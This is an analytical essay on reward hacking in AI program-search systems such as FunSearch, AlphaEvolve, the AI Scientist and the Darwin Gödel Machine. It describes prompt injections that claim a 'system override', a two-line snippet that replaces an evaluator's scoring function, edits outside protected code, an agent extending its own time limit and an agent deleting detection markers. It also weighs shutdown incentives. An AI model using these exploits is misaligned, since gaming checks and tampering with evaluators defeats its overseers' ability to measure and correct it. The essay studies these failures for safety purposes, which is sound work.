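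Early programs behaved as the researchers had hoped. They asked the oracle whether the function was periodic or a polynomial, then had the second model write a search procedure based on the answers. The oracle had instructions to answer only simple questions and never to reveal the function, but certain wordings made it reveal the formula, for example by beginning its answer with a remark about whether 1/(x+6) is periodic. A leak took 10 units to obtain and was worth 1,000, so the best programs became those that obtained one fastest.

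The researchers then restricted the oracle to "yes" or "no" and counted any other reply as "yes". A single yes or no cannot contain a formula, so this closed the leak. The cheap model still got many answers wrong. The final program beat versions that could not call language models, but it was less reliable than the researchers had hoped.

The second experiment was a logic puzzle with three guards and three doors. One guard (the angel) always tells the truth, one always lies, and one tells the truth only when the question concerns the prize behind Door A. The doors hide $0, $100 and $110, and the player may ask two yes-or-no questions. A perfect strategy is to ask a guard, "Would you say yes if I asked whether the $110 is behind Door A?" A liar has to lie about his own lie, so even his answer is correct. If the answer is no, asking the same question about Door B shows whether the $110 is there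 or behind Door C.

The evaluator played each program through all 36 arrangements of guards and doors, with cheap language models as the guards. Opening a door at random earns $70 on average. AlphaEvolve found the perfect strategy within minutes, but the strategy earned only $83 because the models could not reliably follow a question inside a question. Later programs changed the wording.

| What the program sent to the guard | Average winnings |
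|---|---|
| The question inside a question | $83 |
| The same question, slightly rephrased | $93 |
| The same, with a request to listen carefully | $94 |
| A direct question, presented as an objective fact-check | $96 |
| A direct question, to be answered as the angel would | $98 |
| A claim that a system error requires the guard to act as the angel | $103 |
| A claim that a system override has suspended the guard's rules | $110 |

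The first three rows are legitimate strategies, and the rest are manipulation. In its notes, the mutation model first identifies the guards' poor understanding as the bottleneck and later proposes prompt injection (sending a language model text that makes it ignore its instructions). One note reads, "We attack the framework of the simulation itself." Georgiev and colleagues do not report a fix.

Of the exploits in the paper, this one comes closest to evaluator tampering. The guards were part of the evaluator, and the last message told a guard to ignore its rules for that question and all later ones. However, the programs used only the channel they had been given and did not change the evaluator's code. Whether this was tampering depends on whether a guard's instructions count as running conditions. The case is also unusual because the evaluator was underpaying a correct solution, and the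 manipulation earned the $110 that the solution would have earned from competent guards.

### What the mathematicians in the user study encountered

Georgiev and colleagues describe a handful of exploits in detail but do not say how many others they saw. The user study by Bäuerle and colleagues covers far more experiments, which people outside Google DeepMind designed for their own research. The 11 participants were faculty members and senior researchers at universities in the United States and Europe. Their coding experience ranged from rarely writing code to fluency in Python. They received a 45-minute introduction before starting and shared a chat channel with AlphaEvolve's developers.

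The study drew on interviews, chat logs and telemetry. The researchers interviewed participants for 45 to 60 minutes after three or four weeks of use. The telemetry automatically recorded every experiment, including its evaluator and the programs it produced. Two researchers independently sorted the interviews and chat messages by theme, then resolved their differences. They used the telemetry mainly as background to what people had said.

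Reward hacking was one of the main themes. One participant said that often when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". Another said that closing the loopholes took a lot of effort. The program that redefined a list's length came from one of these experiments. The developers had seen similar exploits in earlier internal use, where programs returned an unexpected type of data that the evaluator turned into a high score.

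For example, suppose an evaluator rewards large sets of points with no three in a line. It loops through the list to check the points, then uses the list's reported length as the score. A list that contains two points but reports a length of a million passes the check and scores a million. Counting the points during the loop would prevent this particular exploit.

The developers had built a critique agent to catch such problems early. Before a run, this language model reads the set-up and compares it with patterns of reward hacking that the AlphaEvolve team already knows. Bäuerle and colleagues report that it effectively identified common hacks before the search began, but that new ones still commonly emerged during runs. They don't list the hacks it caught or count those it missed. They describe many of their tools as simple first versions with limited evidence of effectiveness.

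Participants found most of the remaining loopholes by trial and error. They launched a short experiment, watched its progress, corrected the evaluator and started again. Some asked for measures besides the main score, such as the best score among programs with no violations.

The paper calls reward hacking frequent but gives no rate, and a percentage of runs would be hard to interpret. If a mathematician runs AlphaEvolve on one problem ten times and closes a loophole after each of the first nine runs, 90% of the runs contain an exploit, even though they all concern the same problem.

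The frequency of exploits also depends on who writes the evaluators. In this study, a language model wrote the first version from the participant's description, and one participant spent little time on that description because correcting the result was easier. Another found that asking the assistant to change one function could destroy the rest of the evaluation code. Carefully handwritten evaluators would probably have fewer loopholes, but they would still have some, as Georgiev and colleagues found.

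A score that blocks every exploit can also leave the search with no measure of partial progress. One participant wanted to cut all the edges of a shape with as few hyperplanes (flat cuts in a high-dimensional space) as possible, and the score counted only whole hyperplanes. A program that had almost succeeded with five scored no better than one that was nowhere near. The participant asked whether partial solutions, such as cutting most of the edges, could earn credit, but pointed out that cutting 99% of them is a very different problem from cutting them all. A developer suggested a high penalty for each missed edge, so that the search could explore incomplete solutions while still ranking complete ones first. Without such a penalty, a score that gives partial credit can keep the search working on near-misses that never become complete solutions.

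### How selection finds a flaw

An exploit can arise without any intention to cheat, and without any program containing a representation of the rule it breaks, because the search loop selects programs only by their score. In the example with eleven points, suppose one new program in a thousand happens to submit a function that dips below zero between them. In a run of 5,000 programs, the chance of at least one such program is over 99%. Even a small dip beats every program that follows the rule, since none of those can score below 0. The loop then gives the winning program to the mutation model as a good example, and a variant with a deeper dip scores better still.

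The graph problem suggests that this can happen in practice. Georgiev and colleagues concealed the task and told AlphaEvolve only to find 100 lists of numbers. Unless the mutation model guessed correctly what the numbers were for, it had no way to identify the straight lines as a mistake, yet the search exploited them. A correct guess is possible, since AlphaEvolve identified the importance of a classical function in another disguised problem, about prime numbers. In search mode, the numerical optimiser inside a candidate program can find such a flaw without the language model.

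The mutation model's knowledge matters more for exploits that need several changes at once. For example, redefining the length of a list raises the score only if the whole new class works, and a language model can write that class in one step because it has seen many like it. The messages to the guards likewise resemble prompt injections that people have written. Bäuerle and colleagues attribute the ingenuity of AlphaEvolve's reward hacks to its use of language models to change code.

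A language model can also work out what an evaluator will accept by reasoning about its code. In a test on stacking blocks to lean as far as possible over a table's edge, the mutation model named the scoring function and its numerical tolerance in its explanation, then placed the stack at twice that tolerance from the limit so that the solution would pass. This was legitimate, but the same reasoning could uncover a check that is too weak. Stronger models seem likely to find more ingenious exploits, although neither paper tests this by running models of different strength with the same flawed evaluator.

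### Ordinary error or predicted behaviour

These exploits can be read as ordinary specification errors, in which people wrote a scoring rule that differed from what they wanted and the search optimised the rule. The same thing happened in a case that few would call cheating. A problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that leave exactly one square uncovered in each row and column of a grid. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a construction that works for every grid size, but scored it only on sizes that are perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found programs that are optimal for all perfect squares, but the one whose results the paper plots is inconsistent on other sizes.

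On the other reading, the exploits are what the argument about strong search predicts, but within a small search space. In the user study, new exploits kept appearing after the critique agent had checked for the known ones, which fits the premise that ways around a constraint return in forms nobody thought to forbid. The puzzle with the guards resembles Soares's story about the laboratory AI, in that the straightforward method stalled and the search moved on to a related method that got around the rules. However, the programs in the puzzle could choose only which two questions to ask, which guards to ask and which door to open.

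The two readings fit the same events but lead to different predictions about what a search does once the flaw is fixed. If exploits are only specification errors, a sound evaluator should end them. If they are a confined form of a more general behaviour, the search should exploit the next weakest constraint, which might lie outside the evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues report ordinary results and no further exploits after the repairs to the graph, polygon and guessing problems. This slightly favours the first reading, but the evidence would be stronger if the candidate programs had been able to reach anything outside the evaluator that would have raised their scores.

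## What a candidate program can reach

The repairs to the graph, polygon and guessing problems ended the exploits, but the programs in those runs had little else to exploit. That may be the only reason the search stayed within its limits. This explanation is easiest to test on FunSearch, whose evolved functions are short and do very little.

### A function that returns one number

In the cap set problem, FunSearch evolves only the `priority` function. The skeleton builds a valid cap set whatever numbers `priority` returns, because it starts with an empty set and never adds a vector that would complete a line. Even if `priority` returns a billion for all three vectors on a line, the skeleton adds at most two of them.

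The skeleton can also produce every cap set that cannot be extended, including all the largest ones. Let S be such a cap set, and let `priority` return 1 for the members of S and 0 for every other vector. The skeleton takes all the members of S first, because no two of them rule out a third. By then it has ruled out every other vector, so it stops with exactly S. The skeleton can return only cap sets of this kind, so a program cannot submit a false one, whereas with only an exact verifier it could submit one but would get no credit for it.

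Romera-Paredes and colleagues say they chose the design for performance, because a skeleton concentrates the mutation model's effort on the part that matters and leaves fewer chances for mistakes. They used the same arrangement for bin packing, where the evolved function takes the size of an item and the free space in each bin as input and returns a priority for each bin. The function can reach almost nothing else, but it still performs very well. On a test with 100,000 items, it used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical lower bound, while best fit, the standard rule that puts each item in the fullest bin with room for it, used 3.79% more than the bound.

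The guarantee covers only the numbers that `priority` returns. The function's body is ordinary Python, which could in principle open a file or replace one of the skeleton's functions before returning. The mutation model would have had to write such code without seeing the scoring function or the other functions that come before `priority`, because FunSearch removes them from the prompt. Beyond that, FunSearch relied on its sandbox. Google DeepMind's public release of the code leaves the sandbox out, so outsiders cannot examine how strict it was.

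### Programs of hundreds of lines

AlphaEvolve relaxes nearly all of these limits. Its candidate programs can have hundreds of lines, run for hours and use specialised chips, and they can import different libraries if the user puts the import list inside an evolve block. In search mode, a program outputs a finished object instead of a ranking, so the object can be invalid and the evaluator has to detect that. This may partly explain why all the exploits in the previous section come from AlphaEvolve, though it also has stronger mutation models and people have tried it on many more problems.

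The commercial version allows larger programs still. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* permits up to 100,000 programs and seven days per run, and recommends at most 50 files and 4,000 to 5,000 lines of code per candidate program. The default mutation model was Gemini 2.5 Flash until the end of June 2026, then Gemini 3.5 Flash, and has been Gemini 3.8 Flash since 29 September. Gemini 4 Argon is due to replace it on 26 October. A newer model may find evaluator flaws that an older one missed, even if candidate programs can reach no more than before.

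### Barriers on record and barriers presumed

Four barriers could keep a candidate program from circumventing its constraints: fixed code outside the evolve block, an evaluator that cannot be edited, time and memory limits, and a sandbox. Some of these are much better documented publicly than others.

| Barrier | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve at Google DeepMind | AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
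| Fixed code | on record: the model writes one function | on record: evolve blocks | on record, but users should check it |
| Evaluator closed to editing | on record | on record | the user's responsibility |
| Time limit | 30 seconds for cap sets | on record for search mode | the user's responsibility; at most 30 minutes advised |
| Memory limit | 2 GB for cap sets | presumed | the user's responsibility |
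| Sandbox | on record, but not public | presumed | the user's responsibility; isolation advised |

"Closed to editing" can mean that the mutation model cannot change the evaluator's source code, or that a candidate program cannot alter the evaluator in memory while both are running. Bäuerle and colleagues state that AlphaEvolve cannot modify the evaluation function, which clearly rules out the first kind of change. Whether the second is possible depends on how the evaluator runs the program.

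Suppose, for example, that the evaluator is a Python module called `grader`. It loads the candidate program into its own process, calls the program's `solve` function and passes the result to `grader.score`. A candidate program could then include these two lines:

`import grader`
`grader.score = lambda result: 10**9`

From then on, every result scores a billion. The files on disk are unchanged, so comparing the source code would not reveal the tampering. If the evaluator instead runs the candidate program in a separate process and reads only its output, the same two lines change only the program's own copy of `grader` and don't affect the score. The mutation model has the same permission to edit in both cases, but the candidate can tamper with the evaluator's `grader` only when they share a process.

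On Google Cloud, the user makes this choice. According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, the service supplies the language models, the program database and the part that writes prompts, while the user designs and builds the evaluator. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* states that AlphaEvolve never runs the evaluator and that the user is responsible for its networking, security and access controls. Candidate programs therefore run on the user's computers, which can range from a laptop to a supercomputer, according to InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026).

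Google Cloud's advice on isolation is not entirely consistent. In its *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve*, the evaluator checks the code for security violations without running it, then runs it in an isolated environment. But where a simple formula gives the score, Google Cloud says that the controller's own process is enough. The controller is the user's program that fetches candidate programs and sends back their scores, each of which must include a code called a lock token. A candidate program running in that process might be able to use the token and the function that submits scores to report a score of its own. There seems to be no published case of this, but a user who took the simpler option would have no sandbox at that point.

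### What Google Cloud tells users to check

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* lists five general techniques. Each makes sense only if Google Cloud thought some particular behaviour was possible. But the techniques are advice, not evidence that any of these behaviours occurred, since companies also warn about things that have never happened.

The first is to search each program for forbidden primitives before running it and reject any that contain them. The list contains `sys`, `os`, `inspect`, `eval`, `exec`, `getattr` and `setattr`. With `os`, a program can delete files or start other programs. `sys` gives access to the modules Python has loaded, and `inspect` can read the source code of functions, possibly including the evaluator's. `eval` and `exec` run text as code, so they can hide an instruction from a simple search, while `getattr` and `setattr` read and replace parts of an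 object by name. A program that only overfits its tests needs none of these. The ban suggests that some programs were expected to read or change their surroundings, which would be tampering or, if they reached other systems, a containment breach.

As printed, the list has large gaps. It omits `subprocess`, which starts other programs, and `open`, which reads and writes files. It would also miss the two lines that replace `grader.score`, because they use ordinary assignment instead of `setattr`. This is the difficulty in the fourth premise, since the same action can take a form nobody thought to forbid. A filter like this is a useful addition to a sandbox but a poor substitute for one.

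The guidance also advises users to verify that the code outside the evolve block is unchanged. Google Cloud calls that code immutable, so the check should be unnecessary if AlphaEvolve rejects every edit outside the markers. The guidance does not explain the check. It may be a precaution against errors in the user's own tools, but it shows that users are not meant to rely on the markers alone.

The next technique is to run the evolved function twice on the same input and compare the outputs, which is meant to catch "randomness hacking". If a program guesses the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all right, so about five out of 5,000 such programs will get a perfect score by luck. A second run will almost always produce different guesses and expose them. However, a program that fixes its random seed will repeat its lucky guesses and pass. A legitimate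 optimiser that starts from random values will fail unless it also fixes its seed.

Another warning sign is a program that finishes within microseconds, because it has probably stored the answer. This check becomes less reliable if it affects the score. If the evaluator penalises very fast programs, a program with a stored answer scores better when it also pauses briefly, so the search loop will favour programs that pause. The same problem arises with any automatic check that feeds into the score, because the search then selects for programs that pass the check, whether or not they do so legitimately.

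Google Cloud advises putting the scoring code in a separate file that the language model cannot see. This makes sense if Google Cloud expected the model to read the code and exploit its weak points, as the model did when it placed a stack of blocks at twice the evaluator's tolerance. Even when the code is hidden, selection can still find a flaw by trial and error, which may be how the flaw in the graph problem was found. A running program can also open the file unless the sandbox or the filter prevents it.

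The guidance also names three specific risks, two of which concern how the user combines scores. If the score is a weighted sum, the search may raise one part without improving the others. If breaking a constraint only lowers the score, the search may favour programs that break it and gain more points elsewhere than they lose. Suppose each gigabyte of memory over the limit earns a program 5 points for speed and loses it 3 in penalties. Each one then adds a net 2 points, so the search will keep adding memory. The guidance recommends a much larger penalty and, if the behaviour persists, a statement in the prompt that such solutions are invalid whatever their score.

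Google's guidance on penalties is inconsistent. Google Cloud recommends a hard gate, which gives every incorrect program a failing score however fast it is, and calls this the primary defence against gaming the metric. Yet in its advice on evaluator design, it recommends soft penalties even for hard constraints, because a program that passes four tests out of five is closer to success than one that passes none. Partial credit is safe only if no gain in speed can outweigh a failed test, and a user may not know in advance how large a gain an incorrect program can achieve.

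Google's servers also apply a safety filter that sometimes drops material as new programs are generated. Google Cloud calls this a silent drop because the user's queue stays empty. If a proposal resembled an attack on a computer system, the filter might remove it before the user saw it, both preventing the attempt and hiding it.

### When the boundary is only a comment

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when a presumed barrier is missing. It used OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, to reduce the memory that a language model needs for a long text. As the model reads, it stores numbers for every piece of text in what is called the KV cache, and the goal was a rule for discarding most of these numbers with little loss of accuracy.

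Each program ranked the items in the cache and was supposed to keep only the best k. In two of four early runs, the search found programs that scored 95.6, the same as with no compression. The mutation model had dropped the five characters `[-k:]`, which select the last k items of a sorted list, so the programs kept everything. After the researchers restored the characters, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0 on the full benchmark with 88% of the cache discarded. The rule the researchers eventually published scores 84.6 under the same conditions.

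For later runs, Poudel and colleagues placed the selection function outside the evolve block and added a comment saying that the markers protected the scoring logic. A run of 500 iterations reached a score of 90.1. They then started three runs of 1,500 iterations, but only one finished. At iteration 1,073, its best program had a genuine score of 90.7. By iteration 1,264, a program scoring 95.6 had replaced it. The mutation model had rewritten the selection function, even though it was outside the evolve block, and dropped the same five characters. Earlier in the run, the model had also cut a data structure outside the block from 22 fields to 5.

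OpenEvolve accepted these edits because the step that applies them did not check whether they were inside an evolve block. Its default prompt did not mention the markers either, so nobody had told the mutation model that any code was off limits. Poudel and colleagues propose changing about ten lines of code to reject such edits, adding a sentence to the prompt, and having the evaluator check for programs that keep everything.

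This is fairly good evidence for the explanation from reach. The researchers tried and failed to close a route that raised the score, and the search used it again. It is weaker evidence of planning, because deleting five characters is an easy mistake to make and selection will preserve any mistake that raises the score. The result also comes from a single run with a fairly small model that was not set to reason before answering. Poudel and colleagues expect stronger reasoning models to be more likely to stay within a boundary that the software does not enforce. That is plausible if the model can see the boundary, but a stronger model is also better at finding ways to raise the score.

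Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing reach in *Let the Barbarians In*. They applied OpenEvolve and two similar systems to ten problems in computer systems research. They observed that letting the language model rewrite a whole file made reward hacking significantly more frequent and more subtle than restricting it to limited edits.

One problem was to place AI models on GPUs without exceeding the GPUs' memory. With whole-file rewrites, OpenEvolve produced a program that deleted the variable holding the memory limit. Reading the limit then caused an error, which the program caught before carrying on, so the limit no longer applied. Another problem was to find cheap routes for copying data between clouds. One rewritten program left out some of the data, which cut the cost by 90%.

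Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with limited edits because the memory limit can then stay outside the evolve block, where the model cannot change it. This works only if the software enforces the block, which the version of OpenEvolve that Poudel and colleagues used did not. Limited edits also do not prevent exploits that work through a program's ordinary output. In a load-balancing problem, a program achieved an excellent balance by giving zero weight to 97% of the components it was supposed to balance. The remedy was therefore a new rule in the evaluator that every component must receive at least one copy.

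*Progress over Points* (2025) takes the opposite approach, letting the language model edit any of the code and then overwriting the critical parts at run time. The task is to train a small language model to a required accuracy as quickly as possible. Whatever the program specifies, the evaluator imposes its own training data, test data and length of test text. It also supplies its own loss function, because one way programs cheated was by changing such core logic. When AlphaEvolve rewrote a loss function for matrix multiplication, the change was harmless because a separate check decided the score. Here the loss determines whether the program succeeds, so rewriting it would be tampering. Even with these protections, a run of about 900 programs cut the training time from the current record of 175.2 seconds to 172.7.

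### Three systems with wider reach

Three systems from Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, and its academic partners are often cited as examples of AI systems that cheat. The most similar to AlphaEvolve is the AI CUDA Engineer (2025), which used language models and an evolutionary loop to write fast GPU kernels. Sakana AI announced very large speed-ups, but outside users soon found that some of the kernels did not do the required computation. Sakana AI acknowledged that a flaw in how the evaluator handled memory had let some kernels avoid the correctness test. By the definitions used here, this was an evaluator exploit much like the ones in AlphaEvolve, although it depended on memory the kernels should not have been able to use.

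The AI Scientist (2024) had more freedom. It proposed research ideas, edited and ran the code for experiments, and wrote papers about the results. When some experiments ran past their time limit, it tried to edit the code that set the limit instead of making the experiments faster. This attempt to change the conditions of the run was a form of tampering. The limit was in code that the system could edit, and the developers had done little to sandbox the system.

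The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) is a coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps versions that do well on tests. In one experiment, its developers wanted to stop it from falsely claiming to have used tools, so they checked its logs for special markers. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, which left the check unable to detect false claims. This was tampering, and because it prevented detection, it also fits the definition of resistance to correction, which does not require a motive. The agent did this inside its sandbox, which suggests that a sandbox protects a check only if the check is outside it.

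A later experiment found a milder failure in the same kind of system. *Harmony Harness* (2026) used the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) to evolve agents that repair security bugs. The search repeatedly produced agents that hard-coded the kinds of crash found in the tasks used to guide it. One treated every bug as a particular kind of memory error in code that decodes text. This is an ordinary evaluator exploit that needed no access to the checking code, so a search does not always use everything it can reach.

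Researchers who build such systems also tend to worry about what a candidate program can reach. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes the risk of hacking as particularly acute when agents can inspect and modify the evaluation infrastructure. Its system uses a second agent to examine each program that passes the evaluator, and excludes programs suspected of cheating from use as parents of new ones. *Evo-Bench* (2026) gives an agent expected answers, a command line and web access so that it can improve another agent's code, then tests that code on a fixed copy with the answers removed.

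Reach could explain why the three Sakana systems behaved differently from FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, but so could several other differences between them. The pattern fits an explanation based on reach: FunSearch's function could not produce an invalid cap set, AlphaEvolve's programs exploited the evaluators that scored them, and two systems that could edit their own limits or logs did so. But the systems also used different language models and worked on different tasks. The AI Scientist and the Darwin Gödel Machine could act, read the result and act again within a single attempt, whereas an AlphaEvolve candidate program is usually the product of one edit. Exact verifiers checked the solutions to many of AlphaEvolve's problems, while some of the Sakana systems had checks that were new and easily fooled.

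The cases also came to light in different ways. Outsiders could examine the AI CUDA Engineer's kernels, but most of AlphaEvolve's rejected programs have never been public. People cite these three systems because they cheated, so a comparison of them leaves out systems with equally wide reach that did not cheat.

Cheng and colleagues' comparison of edit sizes is more informative because it varies the scope of edits within the same framework, though it concerns evaluator exploits, not sandbox escapes. A controlled test on AlphaEvolve would run the same mutation model on the same problems, with and without an open route out of the evaluator that would raise the score if used. There seems to be no such published test.

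## Search without a persistent agent

Nobody has reported a containment breach or resistance to correction in FunSearch or AlphaEvolve. One possible reason is their limited reach. Another is that neither system contains anything that would gain from escaping or staying switched on. Omohundro's chess robot resists shutdown because its goal extends beyond the current move. A program search also pursues a goal in some sense, since its scores keep rising for thousands of cycles, so it matters which part of the system holds the goal and for how long.

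### Where the goal is

The user holds the goal for longest. The user decides what counts as success, writes the evaluator, starts the run and can stop it. The user can also influence the search through the prompt. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve makes the most of any advice in the prompt while keeping its gist, so an expert's idea of what a solution should look like can shape a whole run.

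The code that ranks programs works throughout the run, but it only does arithmetic. FunSearch's version turns a list of scores into probabilities and samples from them. The calculation is the same whatever the scores measure, and the code has no information about users, computers or off switches.

Only the mutation model could represent such things. Within a single call, it can reason about how to raise a score, as it did when it proposed in its notes to attack the framework of the guard puzzle. The call ends once the model has written its edit, and the next call starts from a new prompt, often with a different model. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues, 2026) used OpenEvolve with models from two companies. From the third phase of each run, each call had a 40% chance of going to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and a 60% chance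 of going to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, so two successive edits would come from different companies' models 48% of the time. Any plan one model had could reach the other only through the prompt, mainly in the text of earlier programs.

The mutation model does bring tendencies from its own training. Developers increasingly train language models on programming tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. NIST, the US standards institute, pointed out in a 2025 web page on cheating in AI evaluations that models may learn to exploit flawed tasks during this training. Even in a single call, the model may therefore tend to pursue a high score by any means, and the search loop would not be the cause.

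A candidate program is the shortest-lived component. The evaluator runs it and records its score, and then the process ends. In search mode, the program may optimize an explicit objective for about 100 seconds, such as reducing the overlap between spheres, but that objective does not refer to the program itself or to anything that happens after it stops.

### Why no program gains from keeping the run going

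Suppose two candidate programs, p and q, are identical except that q contains extra code that would prevent the user from stopping the run. Both return the same object, so the evaluator gives them the same score. If the run then lasts another thousand cycles, q's score doesn't change, because the later scores go to other programs. FunSearch would be slightly more likely to select p, because it is shorter.

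A persistent agent that learns from long-term reward is in a different position. Reinforcement learning often judges an action by the total

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the next two, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. If the agent expects a reward of 1 at every step and γ is 0.99, the present step is worth 1 and all the later ones together are worth 99. A shutdown after this step would remove 99% of G, so the agent has a strong reason to prevent it. With γ = 0, the same shutdown costs nothing. AlphaEvolve credits each program only with its own score, which corresponds to γ = 0.

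This holds even if the length of the run depends on its results, as it did for Bhan and colleagues. They searched for tables of 0s and 1s with as many 1s as possible, in which no three rows and three columns cross only at 1s. Each run started with three phases of 100 cycles. They then added another phase whenever the last one had raised the record without reaching the best known upper bound, so slow progress could prolong a run.

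However, their scoring rule does not reward a program for holding back. A program that beats the record earns four points for every 1 in its table, plus at most half a point for a second, experimental table. For tables with 11 rows and 21 columns, the upper bound on the number of 1s is 116. If the record is 114, a program that reaches 116 earns at least 464 points but rules out another phase. A program that stops at 115 leaves room for one but earns at most 460.5 points, so selection favours the program that reaches 116, even though it brings the run closer to its end.

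The design of the loop removes the reason to keep the whole run going, but a single program could still benefit from exceeding its time limit. In search mode, a program usually does better with more time, so it would gain from running for 200 seconds when its limit is 100. Only enforcement of the limit prevents this. Evading the limit would count as resistance to correction by the definitions used here, and the AI Scientist's attempt to extend its own time limit shows that the incentive is real.

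### What passes from one cycle to the next

Each call to the model starts afresh and no part of the system persists as an agent, but some things carry over between cycles, most importantly code. For example, AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication optimiser was built up through 15 mutations. Code can also serve as a memory by storing results. Bhan and colleagues published seven programs that matched the best possible values. Two of them do little more than print a table already written in the code, and three others start from such a table and try to improve it.

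Comments in the code also carry over, and a comment could in principle help a passage persist even if the passage doesn't raise the score. Suppose the mutation model deletes a useless passage from a program in 10% of cycles. After 50 cycles, the passage survives in about 0.5% of lines of descent. If adding a comment that marks the passage as essential lowers the deletion rate to 2%, it survives in about 36%. These numbers are invented and there seems to be no published case, but the mechanism requires only a model that tends to keep code marked as essential. This would be a very weak kind of resistance to change, since it would protect a few lines from a language model's edits but would not enable the program to stop a user from ending the run.

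Search mode also passes on the best object found so far, and parallel threads build on one another's best objects. An object such as a list of coordinates contains no instructions, so later steps can improve on it but can hardly get a plan from it. People also decide how much to pass on. When Georgiev and colleagues wanted a general construction, they showed AlphaEvolve its earlier best solutions only for small sizes, and found that this encouraged more fundamental ideas.

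If the sandbox preserves files between evaluations, a candidate program could create another form of memory by saving its progress in a file for later programs to read. Programmers often do this in long calculations, so a mutation model might well write such code without any intent to evade a limit. Later programs would then benefit from work done in earlier time slots, and selection would keep the code if it raised their scores.

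The largest change comes from training the mutation model during the search. Bhan and colleagues contrast AlphaEvolve, which does not train on the problem it is solving, with TTT-Discover, a 2026 system that adapts the model's weights to that problem. Without such training, an exploit spreads only through programs that contain it or prompts that show it. Training on a successful exploit can make the model more likely to write similar code in every later call, including calls that start from programs without an exploit.

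Training does not by itself give the model a reason to keep the run going. If training rewards each edit only for its own score, γ is still 0. If it also rewards an edit for the success of later programs descended from it, γ is above 0 and a longer run brings a higher total reward. An engineer might reasonably choose the second option, since an edit that does nothing now may allow a large improvement later. The argument that no part of the system gains from preventing shutdown therefore depends on how the designer assigns credit, and a fairly small change in that could invalidate it.

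### Tools, agents and services

People were arguing about whether a powerful AI needs to be an agent long before FunSearch. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, raised the question in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of the organisation now called MIRI. *Tools versus agents* sets out his definitions of tool AI and agent AI. A tool AI calculates which action would maximise some parameter P, given the data it has, and then summarises the calculation for the user, including the action's likely intermediate outcomes and other actions that would also give a high P. An agent AI makes the same calculation and carries out the action.

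The same post illustrates the difference with an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. An agent might carry out the first plan, whereas a person who reads both can choose the second. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces Karnofsky's own example, Google Maps. It plans routes far better than he can but has no "utility" that it seeks to maximise, although an observer could fit a utility function to its behaviour.

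AlphaEvolve meets the first half of Karnofsky's definition of a tool but not the second, because the user receives programs and scores with no reliable account of their side effects. For example, Gupta and colleagues had to work out for themselves that the cache policy Policy12 gained speed by losing data, which a good summary would have included. Tools and agents make the same calculation, so a flaw in P gives both the same bad proposal. The tool is safer only if somebody examines the proposal before using it and recognises what is wrong.

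Yudkowsky's answer, *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, classifies the proposal as a planning oracle that does not modify itself, where an oracle is an AI that only answers questions. AlphaEvolve fits this description within a single run because it does not change its own loop or the weights of its mutation models. It fits less well over several years, because AlphaEvolve has shortened Gemini's training by 1% and newer Gemini models have since become its mutation models. But people decided to use the faster code and adopt the new models.

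The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tool AIs will become agents, for two reasons. First, a system that acts for itself is faster and more useful than one that waits for approval, so its owners will do better than their competitors. Second, agency improves thinking, because a system learns more when it can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and which outside resources to consult. A company might therefore turn a tool into an agent just to get better answers.

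The history of these systems partly supports his view. FunSearch could change one function, while AlphaEvolve can change a whole file and use evolved instructions. Georgiev and colleagues would like AlphaEvolve to choose the settings of its own search, which they describe as a significant step towards autonomy. Google DeepMind (2026) wrote in its May update that the next breakthroughs will come from algorithms that "can learn, evolve and optimize themselves". But Gideoni and colleagues found that random sampling matched AlphaEvolve on some problems, so a more elaborate search does not always give better results. A system can also choose how to search without acquiring a stake in its own survival. If AlphaEvolve set its own selection temperature, it would have more autonomy, but no program's score would depend on whether the run continued.

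*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes thinking of AI as a growing collection of services that each perform particular tasks, and objects to the assumption that a very capable AI must be a single mind with a utility function. In Drexler's model, many separate AI systems can speed up AI research without any one of them rewriting itself. Progress does not depend on agents, which are one kind of product among others.

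AlphaEvolve is a good example of such a service, because it improved a kernel, a chip design and a scheduling rule as separate tasks with separate evaluators. It shows that some advanced research does not need a persistent agent. It does not show that developers will stop at services, and Gwern's argument gives a reason to think they will not. Gwern's prediction about what people will find profitable is compatible with Drexler's claim about what is possible, so both can be right.

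### Counterexample, irrelevant case or support

The record of FunSearch and AlphaEvolve has three main readings, reconstructed from the arguments already described rather than taken from particular authors.

Yudkowsky located the danger in the search itself, and his hypothetical paper-clip time machine had no desires or memory. A sceptic can call AlphaEvolve and FunSearch a counterexample. AlphaEvolve has beaten experts at problems they cared about, and users have run thousands of experiments with no reported breach or resistance. If strong search alone were dangerous, the sceptic would expect some sign of it by now.

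But the time machine produced dangerous outputs only because killing the programmers would lead to more paper clips. Killing mathematicians does not make a cap set larger, and blocking an off switch does not raise a program's score, so even a perfect search would not favor either. Someone who believes the claim should therefore also expect no reports of programs resisting shutdown. The absence of reports of programs acquiring extra computing power is more informative, because search mode would reward it, but only if the programs had some way to get it.

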